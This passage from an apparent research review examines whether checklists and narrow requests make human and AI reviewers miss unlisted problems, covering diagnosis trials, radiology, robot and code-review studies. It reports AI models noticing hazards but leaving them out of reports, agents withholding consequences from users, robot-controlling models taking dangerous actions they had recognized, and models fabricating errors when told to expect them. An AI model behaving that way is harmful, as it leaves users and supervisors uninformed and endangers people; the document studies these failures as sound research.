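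A control group of 30 students gave only a final diagnosis. Another 31 also received a prompt to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. The remaining 29 received the same prompt and an alphabetical list of 17 possible diagnoses. Each student's list included the right diagnosis for only three of the six patients, either the first three or the last three. The researchers warned these students that the right diagnosis might not be on the list.

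| | Control | Prompt only | Right answer on the list | Right answer not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final diagnoses | 49% | 53% | 75% | 43% |
| Adjusted difference from control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | – | +4 (−5 to +14) | +23 (+11 to +34) | −3 (−15 to +9) |
| Right answer among the diagnoses students wrote down | – | 69% | 89% | 66% |
| Average confidence (10 to 100) | 59 | 65 | 73 | 68 |
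| Average time per patient (min:sec) | 2:59 | 3:28 | 3:52 | 4:20 |

Having the right answer on the list clearly helps a lot, while the effect of leaving it off is uncertain. After adjusting for case difficulty, the best estimate is a loss of three points, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of nine. Kämmer and colleagues designed the study to detect large effects, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss.

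The prompt-only group may be a better comparison than the control group, because students with a list also had the prompt. Compared with the prompt alone, the adjusted estimates are a gain of about 19 points when the list contained the answer and a loss of about seven when it didn't. By a rough calculation, the confidence interval for the second estimate runs from a loss of 19 points to a gain of five. That still includes zero, but some harm looks more likely here than in the comparison with the control group.

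If the incomplete list did harm, it probably did so when students chose a final answer, not when they were thinking of possible diagnoses. Students with the incomplete list wrote down the diagnosis missing from it in 66 percent of cases, almost as often as students with only the prompt. They also ordered about as many tests as the other groups, and equally relevant ones, so the list doesn't seem to have narrowed their search. But when students had written down the right diagnosis, those with the incomplete list chose it as their final answer roughly 65 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for those with only the prompt. Some students may have considered the right answer and then trusted the list instead.

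The list also raised students' confidence by about ten points on the 100-point scale, whether or not it contained the correct diagnosis. When the correct diagnosis was missing, students were therefore more confident than the control group but no more accurate. This resembles the fault-tree experiments, in which people underestimated what an incomplete diagram left out despite an explicit warning. A supervisor who uses a reviewer's confidence to decide which work needs a second look could be misled by this kind of unwarranted confidence.

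By these estimates, a list that raises accuracy by 23 points when it contains the right diagnosis and lowers it by three when it doesn't would improve average accuracy if it contained the right diagnosis for more than about 12 percent of patients. If the true loss were 15 points, the threshold would be about 40 percent. A reasonable list of common causes should easily pass either threshold. But the losses would fall on patients with unusual diseases, whom physicians are already more likely to misdiagnose.

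The experiment may understate the harm to patients whose disease is missing from the checklist. To balance the design, the researchers had to leave common diseases off the lists too, including pneumonia, the easiest case in the study. Students can probably remember pneumonia without help but might not remember a rare disease. Experienced physicians might react differently from students in either case.

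Diagnosis also differs from most reviews in that each of these patients had one right answer, so choosing a listed diagnosis meant rejecting the unlisted one. A programmer who reports an unchecked database query can still report a rounding error. But a programmer can also stop after finding the listed bugs, whereas the students had to keep working until they reached a diagnosis. The experiment therefore can't show how often a list would make reviewers miss additional flaws.

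### Before or after forming a judgment

A physician can read a list of diagnoses before examining the patient or use it afterwards to check a conclusion. The evidence about which approach is better is mixed and mostly indirect.

Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2015), in *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, favor using a checklist after making a diagnosis. They cite their earlier experiments, in which clinicians made fewer errors when they used a checklist to review their ECG interpretations and diagnoses of heart valve disease. Both experienced and inexperienced clinicians benefited.

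Kämmer and colleagues give reasons for starting early. The diagnoses physicians have in mind affect which questions they ask and which tests they order, and a diagnosis that occurs to them late is easy to miss even when new evidence supports it. They also cite a randomized trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues, with general practitioners and simulated patients, which they say suggests that only early consideration of alternatives improves accuracy. However, their own experiment doesn't support this explanation, because students who had the list from the start didn't order a different number of tests or more relevant ones.

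The disagreement may come from differences between the tasks. An ECG is complete before anyone reads it, so a physician who uses a checklist afterward can still go back and find something they overlooked. After a consultation, the patient may have gone home before the physician finds the right question on the list. Code is more like an ECG, since a reviewer can always go back to it.

A checklist can still mislead people who form their own judgment first. Shimizu's students wrote down their own answers before reading the list of diagnoses, and on the easy cases some of them must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

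## Do AI models leave out hazards they were not asked about?

AI models often leave out hazards that fall outside the user's request, including ones they nearly always mention when the request is open-ended. This varies greatly by model, and at least one reported the extra hazard even when told not to. The models seem to notice these hazards but not report them, which may be why a second model with an open-ended instruction could find them.

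### A nodule and an emergency

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) provides the main evidence. Shin made 64 short radiology texts by pairing each of eight descriptions of a lung nodule with each of eight descriptions of a second, life-threatening finding, such as a tension pneumothorax (trapped air pressing on the lungs and heart). Four models read each text under three instructions: work up the nodule in detail (focused), report only the nodule and mention nothing else (exclusive), and report all clinically significant findings (open). Two AI judges decided whether each answer mentioned the second finding.

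This design includes the open-ended condition that was missing when radiologists overlooked a breast mass while marking nodules. Shin measures the effect of the narrow task with what the paper calls the inattentional gap:

gap = R(open) − R(narrow)

R is 1 if the model reported the second finding and 0 if it didn't. Shin averages the gap only over texts where the model reported that finding under the open instruction. If a model misses the finding even under the open instruction, it may be unable to recognize it, so its failure to report it under the narrow instruction is no evidence that the narrow instruction caused the omission.

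Because of these exclusions, random variation can only widen the gap. A model that mentioned the finding in a random 80 percent of its answers, whatever the instruction, would appear to have a 20-point gap. This hardly matters for the texts, where the models reported almost everything under the open instruction, but it could matter for a second experiment with images.

For that experiment, Shin took 12 chest images and pasted a small yellow star or a faint disc onto the left or right lung, making 48 pictures. Shin asked the same models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw, "including anything unexpected or artificial".

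| Model | Second finding, focused | Second finding, exclusive | Second finding, open | Star, counting ribs | Star, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | about 100% | 0% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | about 100% | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | about 100% | 54% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | about 100% | 50% | 79% |

The focused request is the most informative because it is ordinary and doesn't forbid anything. When Shin ran it again three weeks later, the judges found that 91 percent of answers contained the requested work-up. In 69 to 75 percent of cases, the two OpenAI models completed the work-up but left out the emergency. They would have scored well on a test of the nodule assessment alone.

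The exact rates are less certain than they look in the table. In the first run, the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, so they would have missed a warning at the end of a long work-up. In the second run, they read whole answers, and the OpenAI models mentioned the emergency 19 to 20 percent of the time, about twice as often as before. The cutoff could explain much of the difference, though the models may also have changed between runs. The 64 texts also cover only eight emergencies, and the 95 percent confidence interval for Haiku's 53 percent, allowing for that, is 33 to 73 percent. The gap is still large for all four models.

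Using models as judges could also distort the results, especially since Haiku was both a judge and a test subject. In *IatroBench* (2026), a test of omissions in medical advice, Claude Opus appeared to withhold more from laypeople than from physicians, by 0.65 points on the test's scale, when it scored its own answers. With an independent judge, the gap shrank to 0.06. Shin rescored Haiku's answers using only the other judge, and no rate moved by more than five points. Shin's judges also only had to decide whether an answer mentioned a particular finding, a fairly easy question, and they nearly always agreed, although no physician checked their decisions.

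The models left out less in 36 driving scenes than in the radiology cases. When asked for the status of the vehicle ahead, they also reported a second hazard, such as a child entering the road, in 58 to 97 percent of cases. Under the exclusive instruction, they still reported it in 8 to 33 percent. Shin thinks these hazards are harder to ignore than the radiology findings. The driving request was also less demanding than a detailed work-up, which may have contributed to the difference.

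### What the images add

The image experiment is weaker evidence about open-ended review, because its open instruction to look for "anything unexpected or artificial" came close to naming the star. The comparison therefore resembles the one between radiologists who marked nodules and radiologists whose form named a breast mass.

The open instruction also produced false alarms. Shin gave the models 11 images with nothing added, and GPT-4o reported an artificial object in four of them, Sonnet in two, GPT-4o mini in one and Haiku in none. No model did so while counting ribs. All four reported objects far more often when one was present, so their answers to the open instruction weren't just guesses.

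Shin later found that the 12 images included two duplicates, an anatomical drawing and a photograph of X-ray equipment. Removing them made little difference. On the remaining images, no model reported an object while counting ribs but missed it under the open instruction. If the gap were due to chance, some such cases should have occurred.

### Why some models speak up

Shin also gave 24 of the radiology texts to three larger models. Under the two narrow instructions, GPT-5 never mentioned the emergency, Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9 percent of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83 to 96 percent. Shin then told Opus that mentioning any other finding or safety caveat would count as failing the task, but it still reported the emergency in 96 percent of cases.

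The results for GPT-5 are less reliable, because it often used up its output allowance on reasoning and returned an empty answer. Only nine pairs of answers remained for the focused request and 21 for the exclusive one. If GPT-5's reasoning ran longest when it covered whether to mention the emergency, the missing answers could be the most relevant ones.

Larger models were not consistently better. GPT-4o left out as much as the smaller GPT-4o mini, and a model's developer was a better predictor of the result than its size. Shin suggests that companies differ in how they weigh following instructions against raising safety concerns when they train their models. This is plausible, but outsiders can't test it without knowing how the models were trained. Reporting unrequested findings also has a drawback. A hospital that uses separate programs for separate findings may have good reason to want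 one of them to report only the nodule, and Opus would be hard to use that way.

### The length of the answer

One explanation for the omissions is that the narrow task uses up a model's attention, as counting passes seems to do for people. Shin tested this by asking zero to three questions about the nodule in 24 texts. If the explanation were right, more questions should have led to more omissions.

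The models always reported the emergency when asked no questions about the nodule, and almost never did when asked one. But Haiku's rate rose from zero with one question to 88 percent with three. The answers also grew longer, averaging 189 characters with one question and 1,046 with three, compared with 1,770 for an open analysis. Shin concludes that output scope, meaning how much the model sets out to report, matters most. An answer planned as two sentences about a nodule has little room for anything else.

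This can't be the whole explanation, because the OpenAI models stayed at zero even with three questions. The number of questions and the length of the answers also rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Asking the same question with different length limits would be a better test.

Some AI systems have no place in their output for extra remarks. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that faced a conflict between a user's stored preferences and a written procedure. In 876 of the 887 runs where the agent resolved the conflict by calling a tool, it produced no text, so the user never learned of the conflict. Similarly, an AI code reviewer that can only return "pass" or "fail" for each checklist item could recognize a rounding error the checklist doesn't cover and have nowhere to report it.

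### Not noticing and not reporting

The zeros under the exclusive instruction are not evidence of blindness, because the models were told to mention nothing else and they obeyed. Shin replies to this objection that people who miss the gorilla are following instructions too, since they were told to count passes. But nobody told those viewers to keep quiet about a gorilla, and when researchers asked them afterwards whether they had seen one, they said no.

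The focused request is different because a doctor who asks for a detailed work-up of a nodule presumably also wants to know if the patient may die of something else today. Leaving that out is a failure whether or not the model detected it. But the omission probably isn't inattentional blindness in the human sense, and Shin also attributes the effect to what the models report rather than what they can detect.

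Asking a model afterwards can't settle the matter the way it did for viewers of the gorilla video, because the model can reread the text before it replies, while the viewers couldn't rewatch the video. Researchers can instead look at the reasoning that some models write before they answer, although it doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models point out problems they weren't asked about, using about 650 images, each paired with an instruction that didn't fit it. One instruction, for example, was to turn off "the computer" when there were several on the desk. GPT-4o pointed out the problem in 35 percent of cases and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in 31 percent. When asked to write out its reasoning first, GPT-4o identified the problem in its reasoning in 41 percent of cases but in its final answer in only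 18 percent, so in many cases it noticed the problem and didn't report it. Four smaller models showed almost no difference between their reasoning and their final answers, so they were probably missing the problems altogether.

Asking about the problem directly raised accuracy to 83 percent for o3 and 65 percent for GPT-4o. But these were yes-or-no questions, so a model could get about half right by guessing. Requiring the model to ask the user a question raised the rate above 94 percent for both. Every image and instruction in the set had a problem, so the experiment couldn't measure how often these methods would cause false alarms.

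Two other benchmarks suggest something similar, but they can't distinguish failing to notice a problem from noticing it and not reporting it. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) finds that most of 15 models rely heavily on an explicit prompt to detect errors in a question's premises. In *MixRea*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that 21 models ignored relevant hints in a story in 9 to 21 percent of multiple-choice questions, which they attribute to inattentional blindness. They didn't test the models without the explicit question, so the hints may have been hard to use.

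No one seems to have independently replicated Shin's experiment yet. The closest test of newer models is *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), which puts six of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, in charge of a robot. Each of its 11 tasks combines a harmless-sounding instruction with a danger in the scene. In one, the instruction is to move a knife, but the only free surface is a child's toy box. Overall, the six models chose dangerous actions 14 percent of the time when they only said what a robot should do and 47 percent of the time when they controlled a simulated arm. Three models with publicly available weights accounted for the increase.

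In 73 percent of the cases in which a model did something dangerous, it had already identified the danger in its reasoning or output. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognized that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, but planned to pour first and mention the gas in its final report. A model that notices a hazard may therefore still not warn anyone in time. When the models controlled a robot, however, they took about a third of their dangerous actions without mentioning the hazard. They may have failed to notice some of these hazards, but some models' reasoning was hidden or incomplete, so they may have noticed others without the record showing it.

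Alt didn't compare narrow with open instructions, so its results can't show whether a narrow request made these models less careful. They do show that cautious models can leave harmless tasks unfinished. The two GPT models acted dangerously in at most 10 percent of cases in any setting, but they didn't finish between 19 and 28 percent of the harmless versions of the tasks.

AI models can also notice a hazard and fail to mention it in more ordinary work. In a case from *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), a shopping agent noted privately that it could only cancel an entire order, not a single item. It didn't tell the customer, who went ahead with the cancellation. When another agent disclosed the rule, its customer decided against canceling.

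*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information was missing from agents' reports on 37 programming tasks. The agents correctly answered 94 percent of questions about their own work, but a reader with only their reports could answer 52 percent. One agent found that changing a password could cause a server error for some users but left this out of its progress reports. Two people who checked a sample estimated that the reports mentioned 55 to 59 percent of the missing information, but with too little detail to be useful. A supervisor who wants to know about unlisted problems may therefore learn more by questioning the agent than by reading its report.

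### Models that miss the gorilla in a chart

Sometimes a model fails to notice a problem, and then an open instruction is not enough. In an early informal test, *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025), Gohel used the dataset in which plotted step counts and body mass indexes form a gorilla. Gohel gave it to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the open question that some of the students had received. Both models made scatter plots and described averages and correlations, but neither noticed anything odd. When Gohel uploaded an image of the plot and asked about it, GPT-4o described an "artistic pattern" and Claude described suspicious curves, but neither recognized the gorilla.

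Gohel never gave the models the version with three hypotheses, so we can't tell from the trial whether hypotheses would have made them perform worse. But even with the open question, the models seem to have relied on summary statistics and barely used their own plots.

Later models also had trouble with plots. Couch and Altman (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, secretly reversed the horsepower figures in a well-known car dataset, so that more powerful cars seemed to use less fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro plotted the data, and all said that more powerful cars used more fuel. They did better on invented datasets, but still caught only about half of the unexpected patterns. Changing the instructions made little difference. The best current models are newer and may read plots better.

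These failures differ from those on Shin's radiology texts, which stated the emergency in words. If a model has described the wrong trend in a plot, allowing it to mention other findings wouldn't help, because it needs to look at the plot again.

### A second model with an open instruction

Shin tested whether a second model, acting as a critic, could catch omissions. GPT-4o mini wrote focused reports on 24 of the radiology texts and mentioned none of the emergencies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each report with the original text and an instruction to flag any critical finding that the report had left out, and it flagged all 24 emergencies.

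On 24 similar texts without an emergency, the critic raised three false alarms, a rate of 12 percent, but none was about an invented emergency. It flagged the classification of the nodule once and missing statements that something was normal or unchanged twice. With so few cases, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 3 to 32 percent, and the critic could miss up to about 14 percent of emergencies.

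Even a 12 percent false-alarm rate could be a burden if emergencies are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 scans show an emergency and the first model reports none of them. The critic would raise 10 real alerts and more than 120 false ones. Radiologists might soon start ignoring its alerts.

The experiment is good evidence for adding a separate open-ended review, but it doesn't show that a different model has to do it. GPT-4o mini reported nearly every emergency itself when it had the open instruction, so running it again with that instruction might have worked just as well.

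Other omissions are much harder to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on accurate notes of medical consultations and on copies with one error each, either a missing fact or an addition or alteration. The best of eight simple judges scored the flawed copy below the original 94 percent of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 63 percent of the time when a fact had been removed. Guessing would give 50 percent. When the same judge saw one note at a time, it flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5 percent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

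One judge's instructions contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line didn't help, but telling the judge to report omissions raised the share of omissions it caught from 13 to 26 percent, with false alarms on 12 percent of accurate notes. It worked better to have the judge first list the facts established in the consultation and then check the note for each one. One version of this procedure caught 25 percent of omissions with false alarms on 2.7 percent of accurate notes, and another caught 37 percent with false alarms on 6.2 percent. The second version also had more room to reason than the simple judges, which may explain part of its advantage.

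Shin's critic probably did so much better because an emergency stands out in a short text, so a critic can spot it without comparing the report with the original line by line. A fact missing from a consultation note may be one of 25 or more that belong there, and nothing in the note shows that it is missing. Fox and colleagues' judges needed a list to find the missing fact, but they could write that list themselves from the consultation, so nobody had to predict which fact would be missing.

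## Do AI reviewers find more errors when told what to look for?

AI reviewers usually find more errors in scientific papers when they have detailed instructions on what to check. In code review, a list of defect types made little difference in one study and lowered detection of the flaws it named in another. None of the studies in this section scored listed and unlisted flaws separately, so they can't show whether a list makes an AI reviewer miss other problems.

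### Three different instructions

In a small pilot for *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) found that GPT-4's answers to specific questions, such as whether a paper contained errors, were much more useful than what it wrote when asked only for a review. They then wrote 13 short computer science papers, each with one deliberate error, and asked GPT-4 to check whether the claims were correct. It found the error in seven papers, while eight other models found none.

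Later work sometimes merges the pilot and the main test. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) write in *FLAWS* that GPT-4 struggled with the 13 papers when asked for a review and did better when asked to find errors. But Liu and Shah used only error-checking prompts on those papers, so the evidence for the comparison comes from the pilot. The score of seven is also generous, because GPT-4 answered each of three prompts three times and one correct answer out of nine counted as a success. With the simplest prompt, it found five of the errors in three attempts.

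Researchers often treat three instructions as if they were the same:

- "Write a review" asks for a summary, strengths, weaknesses and often a score. A model can do all of this without checking a single equation.
- "Find the errors" drops the other duties but doesn't name any flaws, so it is open-ended review in the strict sense.
- "Check for these errors" adds a list, which makes it directed review.

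A study that compares only "write a review" with "check for these errors" changes the task as well as adding a list, so it can't show which change affected the number of errors found.

Liu and Shah also tested the third instruction on its own. Authors who submit to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, fill in a checklist about their paper. The researchers chose items that authors had answered with "yes", gave GPT-4 the relevant section of the paper, and asked it the same question. GPT-4 answered correctly in 86.6 percent of 119 cases. A reviewer who accepted every "yes" would have scored the same, because the authors were right equally often. GPT-4 was still more useful, because it disagreed with 75 percent of the authors' wrong answers. By a rough calculation, it caught 12 of 16 and wrongly disputed about 12 of the 103 right answers.

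### How many planted errors AI reviewers find

Xi and colleagues tested only the second instruction. They used AI models to plant errors that undermine a paper's main claims, producing 713 flawed versions of recent machine learning papers. Five models then listed the passages they judged most likely to contain an error. GPT-5 did best. Its top ten passages included the planted error 39 percent of the time, and its top three included it 19 percent of the time. A person using the longer list would find about twice as many errors but have to check more than three times as many passages.

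Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, tested systems that write full reviews. Their own system keeps a log of claims to verify and decides what to read next based on what it has found. Its reviews identified 27 percent of planted logical errors, compared with 21 percent for the best competing system.

Newer models have done better on other sets of errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71, Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 42. All the systems together, including two commercial reviewing services, found 93. Litvak also cites an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in eight other subject areas, where the best setup found 71.6 percent. Litvak's paper doesn't quote the prompt or measure false alarms, so it is unclear which of the three instructions the models received. GPT-5.5 made 512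 comments while finding its 71 errors, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were right.

The percentages from these tests aren't comparable, because the researchers decided how hard the errors would be. Litvak threw out a first set because the models found nearly every error. Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so current detection rates are probably higher.

The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. From one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their preregistration (a plan published before a study begins). Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers reported only the results that suited them. A list might help here, since a standard reporting checklist would include an item for the deleted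 statement, but Litvak didn't test one.

### One sentence against 978 lines

Two studies compared an ordinary request to review a scientific paper with more specific instructions. The first, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Two models with publicly available weights found 12.1 percent of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. They found 22.2 percent when also told to check the numbers in the abstract against the results, and to check statements about figures and tables against the figures and tables themselves.

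Those instructions describe two of the test's three kinds of error fairly closely. The third kind was reversed conclusions and trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls when the tables show that it rises. A separate detection rate for this kind would have come close to showing how the instructions affect the detection of unlisted flaws, but Alharbi gives rates by type for the ordinary review and only totals for the more specific instructions.

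Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used newer models and a much longer prompt. They planted 357 errors of four types in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers: misreported citations, inconsistent numbers, faulty mathematics, and general problems such as an abstract that contradicts the paper. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report. The long prompt had 978 lines and contained the working instructions for Skepthical, a reviewing system the same researchers built.

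| Share of planted errors found | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |

The long prompt helped most where the short one had found the smallest share of errors. Gemini found 2 percent of the mathematical errors in astrophysics with the short prompt and 45 percent with the long one. GPT-5.5 found about three quarters of them with either prompt. Some models apparently check the mathematics in every review, while others do so only when instructed to.

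Claude Code, in the last row, is Anthropic's coding agent, which can run programs and fetch documents. With the short prompt, it read each astrophysics paper and replied without running any code. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts to check the papers' claims. The long prompt therefore changed how the agent worked, and a plain list of error types might not have had the same effect.

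Claude Code didn't carry out every check, even with 978 lines of instructions. It could have fetched the cited papers but never did, and it found only 27 percent of the citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical's software always retrieves the cited papers, and it found 47 percent. Similarly, in the experiments with volunteers, reminders didn't help people find rare targets, but a checklist they had to complete did. Retrieval gave Skepthical no advantage on the machine learning papers, perhaps because the models' training data already covered that literature well.

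Zubeldia and colleagues also ran every system on copies without planted errors and had other AI models and automated checks judge the resulting reports. With the long prompt, 3.4 to 22.7 percent of the single models' reports were clearly false, depending on the model and the field. Reports about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30 percent of mathematical reports were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning, compared with 3 percent of reports about general problems. Asking for mathematical checks can therefore help a system find more real errors but still create a lot of extra work.

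All four types of planted error match parts of the long prompt, so the detection rates cover only listed flaws. The clean copies provide weak evidence about unlisted ones. The long prompt roughly halved the number of general problems that the models reported, and few of those reports were false. On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5's reports of all types fell from 131 (12 false) to 69 (nine false), so the number that might have been useful fell from about 120 to 60.

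But the long prompt raised detection of the planted general problems for every model in both fields, so the missing reports probably weren't about the kinds of problem the researchers planted. They could have been minor complaints of the sort that fill out a referee report, or serious problems that the instructions didn't cover. Sorting them would be an easy way to learn whether the long prompt narrowed the review.

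Neither study included a plain request to find errors, so the list may deserve only some of the credit for the improvement.

### Lists of flaw types for code

In two studies of code, models looked for problems both with and without a list, which comes closer to isolating the list's effect.

In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026) used 1,438 real changes to programs written in Go. Their main comparison was between asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for the single most important problem and asking it for every potential problem. Both prompts contained the same list of 13 defect types, from faulty logic to untidy spacing.

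The researchers scored each comment by passing it to a second model that revises code. They counted a success if any comment led to exactly the change the human developers eventually made. The success rate was 17.2 percent for the single most important problem and 21.8 percent for all problems. This measure is strict, since even the human reviewers' comments succeeded only 36.1 percent of the time.

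A model that reports everything has more chances to succeed, and here it made 3.1 comments on average. Its first choice doesn't seem to have improved. In runs where the model also saw related code, its top-ranked comment succeeded 19.0 percent of the time when it reported everything, compared with 18.3 percent for its only comment when it reported one problem. Counting all its comments raised the success rate from 19.0 to 25.6 percent. The gain therefore came from lower-ranked problems that the model would otherwise have left out, much as models left out emergencies when a doctor asked only about a nodule.

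In a side experiment, Sun and colleagues removed the defect types and the step-by-step review instructions and asked the model for all potential issues. The success rate rose from 21.8 to 22.4 percent when the model was given only the change, and fell from 25.6 to 24.4 percent when it was also given the most useful combination of related code. Together, the list and instructions made little difference. The list left almost nothing out, so the experiment is a poor test of what happens to unlisted flaws. The researchers didn't measure false alarms, and a comment that didn't match the developers' change might still have been right.

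In *iCodeReviewer*, Peng, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied security flaws in 682 programs from one company's code reviews. About half of the programs had a confirmed flaw. In the rest, someone had raised a concern that developers judged to be a false alarm. The researchers tried three approaches: asking a model to name any security flaws, giving it a list of flaw types to check in a single prompt, and using their own system, iCodeReviewer, which has a separate procedure for each type.

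iCodeReviewer first analyzes the program to decide which flaw types are possible. A program that never reserves memory, for example, can't forget to release it. For each type that remains, the model then answers a series of questions. To look for unreleased memory, it works out what the program's external functions do, traces every path from the point where the program reserves memory, and decides whether any path ends without releasing it.

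The table shows the results for the model Qwen 2.5. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real.

| Instruction | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Name any security flaws | 41% | 74% |
| Check for everything on the list, in one prompt | 31% | 62% |
| iCodeReviewer without its detailed procedures | 43% | 75% |
| Full iCodeReviewer | 63% | 75% |

Putting the whole list in one prompt lowered the model's detection rate and precision, although every flaw in the data belonged to a category on the list. The same happened with a version of DeepSeek R1, whose detection rate fell from 47 to 44 percent and precision from 67 to 55 percent. In one example, Qwen used an item from the list to report that an attacker could inject operating system commands into a program that never ran any.

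Selecting only the relevant flaw types brought detection back to about the level achieved with the open request. Most of the improvement beyond that came from the detailed procedures. In research on software inspection, human inspectors also did better with reading procedures than with plain checklists.

These results may not generalize. Developers at the company wrote the procedures, and the researchers tested them on the company's own code, so they may work less well elsewhere. Both models are now old, and newer ones may handle a long list better. Peng and colleagues also cite a comparison by Yu and colleagues in which a prompt with flaw types did better than other prompts. The list had one advantage in Peng and colleagues' own study, where engineers judged 33 percent of Qwen's comments to be explicit and accurate with the list and 22 percent without it.

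### Shorter lists and separate passes

Zubeldia and colleagues also tested a shorter version of their long prompt. With GPT-5.5, switching from the long prompt to the shorter one raised detection from 61.3 to 68.9 percent in astrophysics but lowered it from 81.1 to 76.1 percent in machine learning. This is mixed evidence for Anthropic's warning that a long instruction file dilutes the rules that matter most. The shorter version still beat the one-sentence request in both fields, so most of the long prompt's 978 lines may be unnecessary.

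*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) also varies the length of checklists for AI judges, using versions that average between about two and seven questions. But these judges grade answers to instructions, and a length that suits grading may not suit a search for hidden errors.

Another option is to check each item, or each kind of error, in a separate pass. Skepthical does this, with separate parts for citations, mathematics, numbers and general problems. In astrophysics it found 70.6 percent of the planted errors, more than any single model that received all the instructions at once. In machine learning it found 76.7 percent, slightly fewer than GPT-5.5 with the long prompt. However, Skepthical also combines models from three companies and requires them to use tools, so its results don't show how much the separate passes contribute.

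The iCodeReviewer results have a similar problem, because its separate checks also contain more detailed instructions than the single list. A cleaner test would give one model the same questions in the same words, first all together and then one at a time. None of these studies did that. They also didn't vary the order of the items or add an "anything else" question at the end.

### Why a list may affect a model differently than a person

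Separate passes are far more practical for a model than for a person. In Litvak's test, a GPT-5.5 review of one paper cost about 30 cents. At that rate, running a separate pass for each question on a 22-item checklist would cost about $6.60, while a person would have to read the paper 22 times. Refine.ink, one of the commercial services in the test, cost about $50 per paper.

Extra passes have to differ to find more errors. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on the same papers, and the repeat runs found no additional errors. Pooling the results of different models raised the total from 71 errors for the best model to 91. Asking one model different questions might also help it find different errors, but the experiment didn't test this.

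More passes also mean more false alarms. If each pass has a probability *p* of raising a false alarm on a paper with no errors, and the passes are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* passes is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

An event with a 5 percent chance per pass has about a 68 percent chance of happening at least once in 22 passes. Running the model may be cheap, but someone still has to check its output.

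Fatigue should also matter less for a model. The Nigerian students with a code checklist may have found fewer errors because they stopped sooner. A model doesn't get tired or impatient to finish, but it can still be given too much in one pass. When Sun and colleagues added a third kind of related code to their best prompt, the success rate fell from 25.6 to 24.9 percent. In one case, after they added the code, the model stopped reporting that a function was receiving the value "http" instead of "tls". The overall drop is small enough to be chance, but a long checklist could make a model miss problems in the same way.

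A bigger concern is that a checklist can work as a leading question. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages, each with three to seven marked language errors. The prompts asked whether there were errors, said there were some, or gave an exact number that was correct, two too high or two too low.

When the number of errors stated in the prompt went up by four, four of the models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, reported between 3.3 and 3.7 more errors on average. The counts from two Gemini models barely changed, though they were too low under every prompt. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when Yang gave no number. When Yang said there were six, it reported the same error plus five that weren't there, including four supposed extra spaces. A low number reduced the count. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from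 reporting 11 errors in one passage to reporting two when the prompt said there were two.

Telling the models the correct number of errors brought their totals much closer to that number but did little to help them find the right errors, as their corrections matched those of human annotators only slightly better. Telling them only that the text contained errors changed the average count by less than one for every model.

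A list of flaw types doesn't state how many flaws there are, so Yang's results apply to it only indirectly. They suggest that the wording of the instruction matters. "Report the injection flaw, the memory flaw and the logging flaw" implies that all three exist, while "say whether any of these is present" doesn't.

However, giving the model an explicit way to answer "none" may not be enough. Alharbi's review form had a field for comments on figures and tables, with instructions to write "not assessable" if the model had no figures. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures anyway.

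## Does an AI-written list of problems narrow a human reviewer's search?

An AI-written list of problems can narrow a human reviewer's search, though the best estimate of the effect is small. In one trial, people reading mammograms were slightly less likely to notice signs of cancer that software had left unmarked. Developers who started from an AI's code review mostly commented on the places it pointed to. In OpenAI's experiments, people found more flaws with an AI's list than without one, but the researchers didn't separately measure how many flaws people found that weren't on the list.

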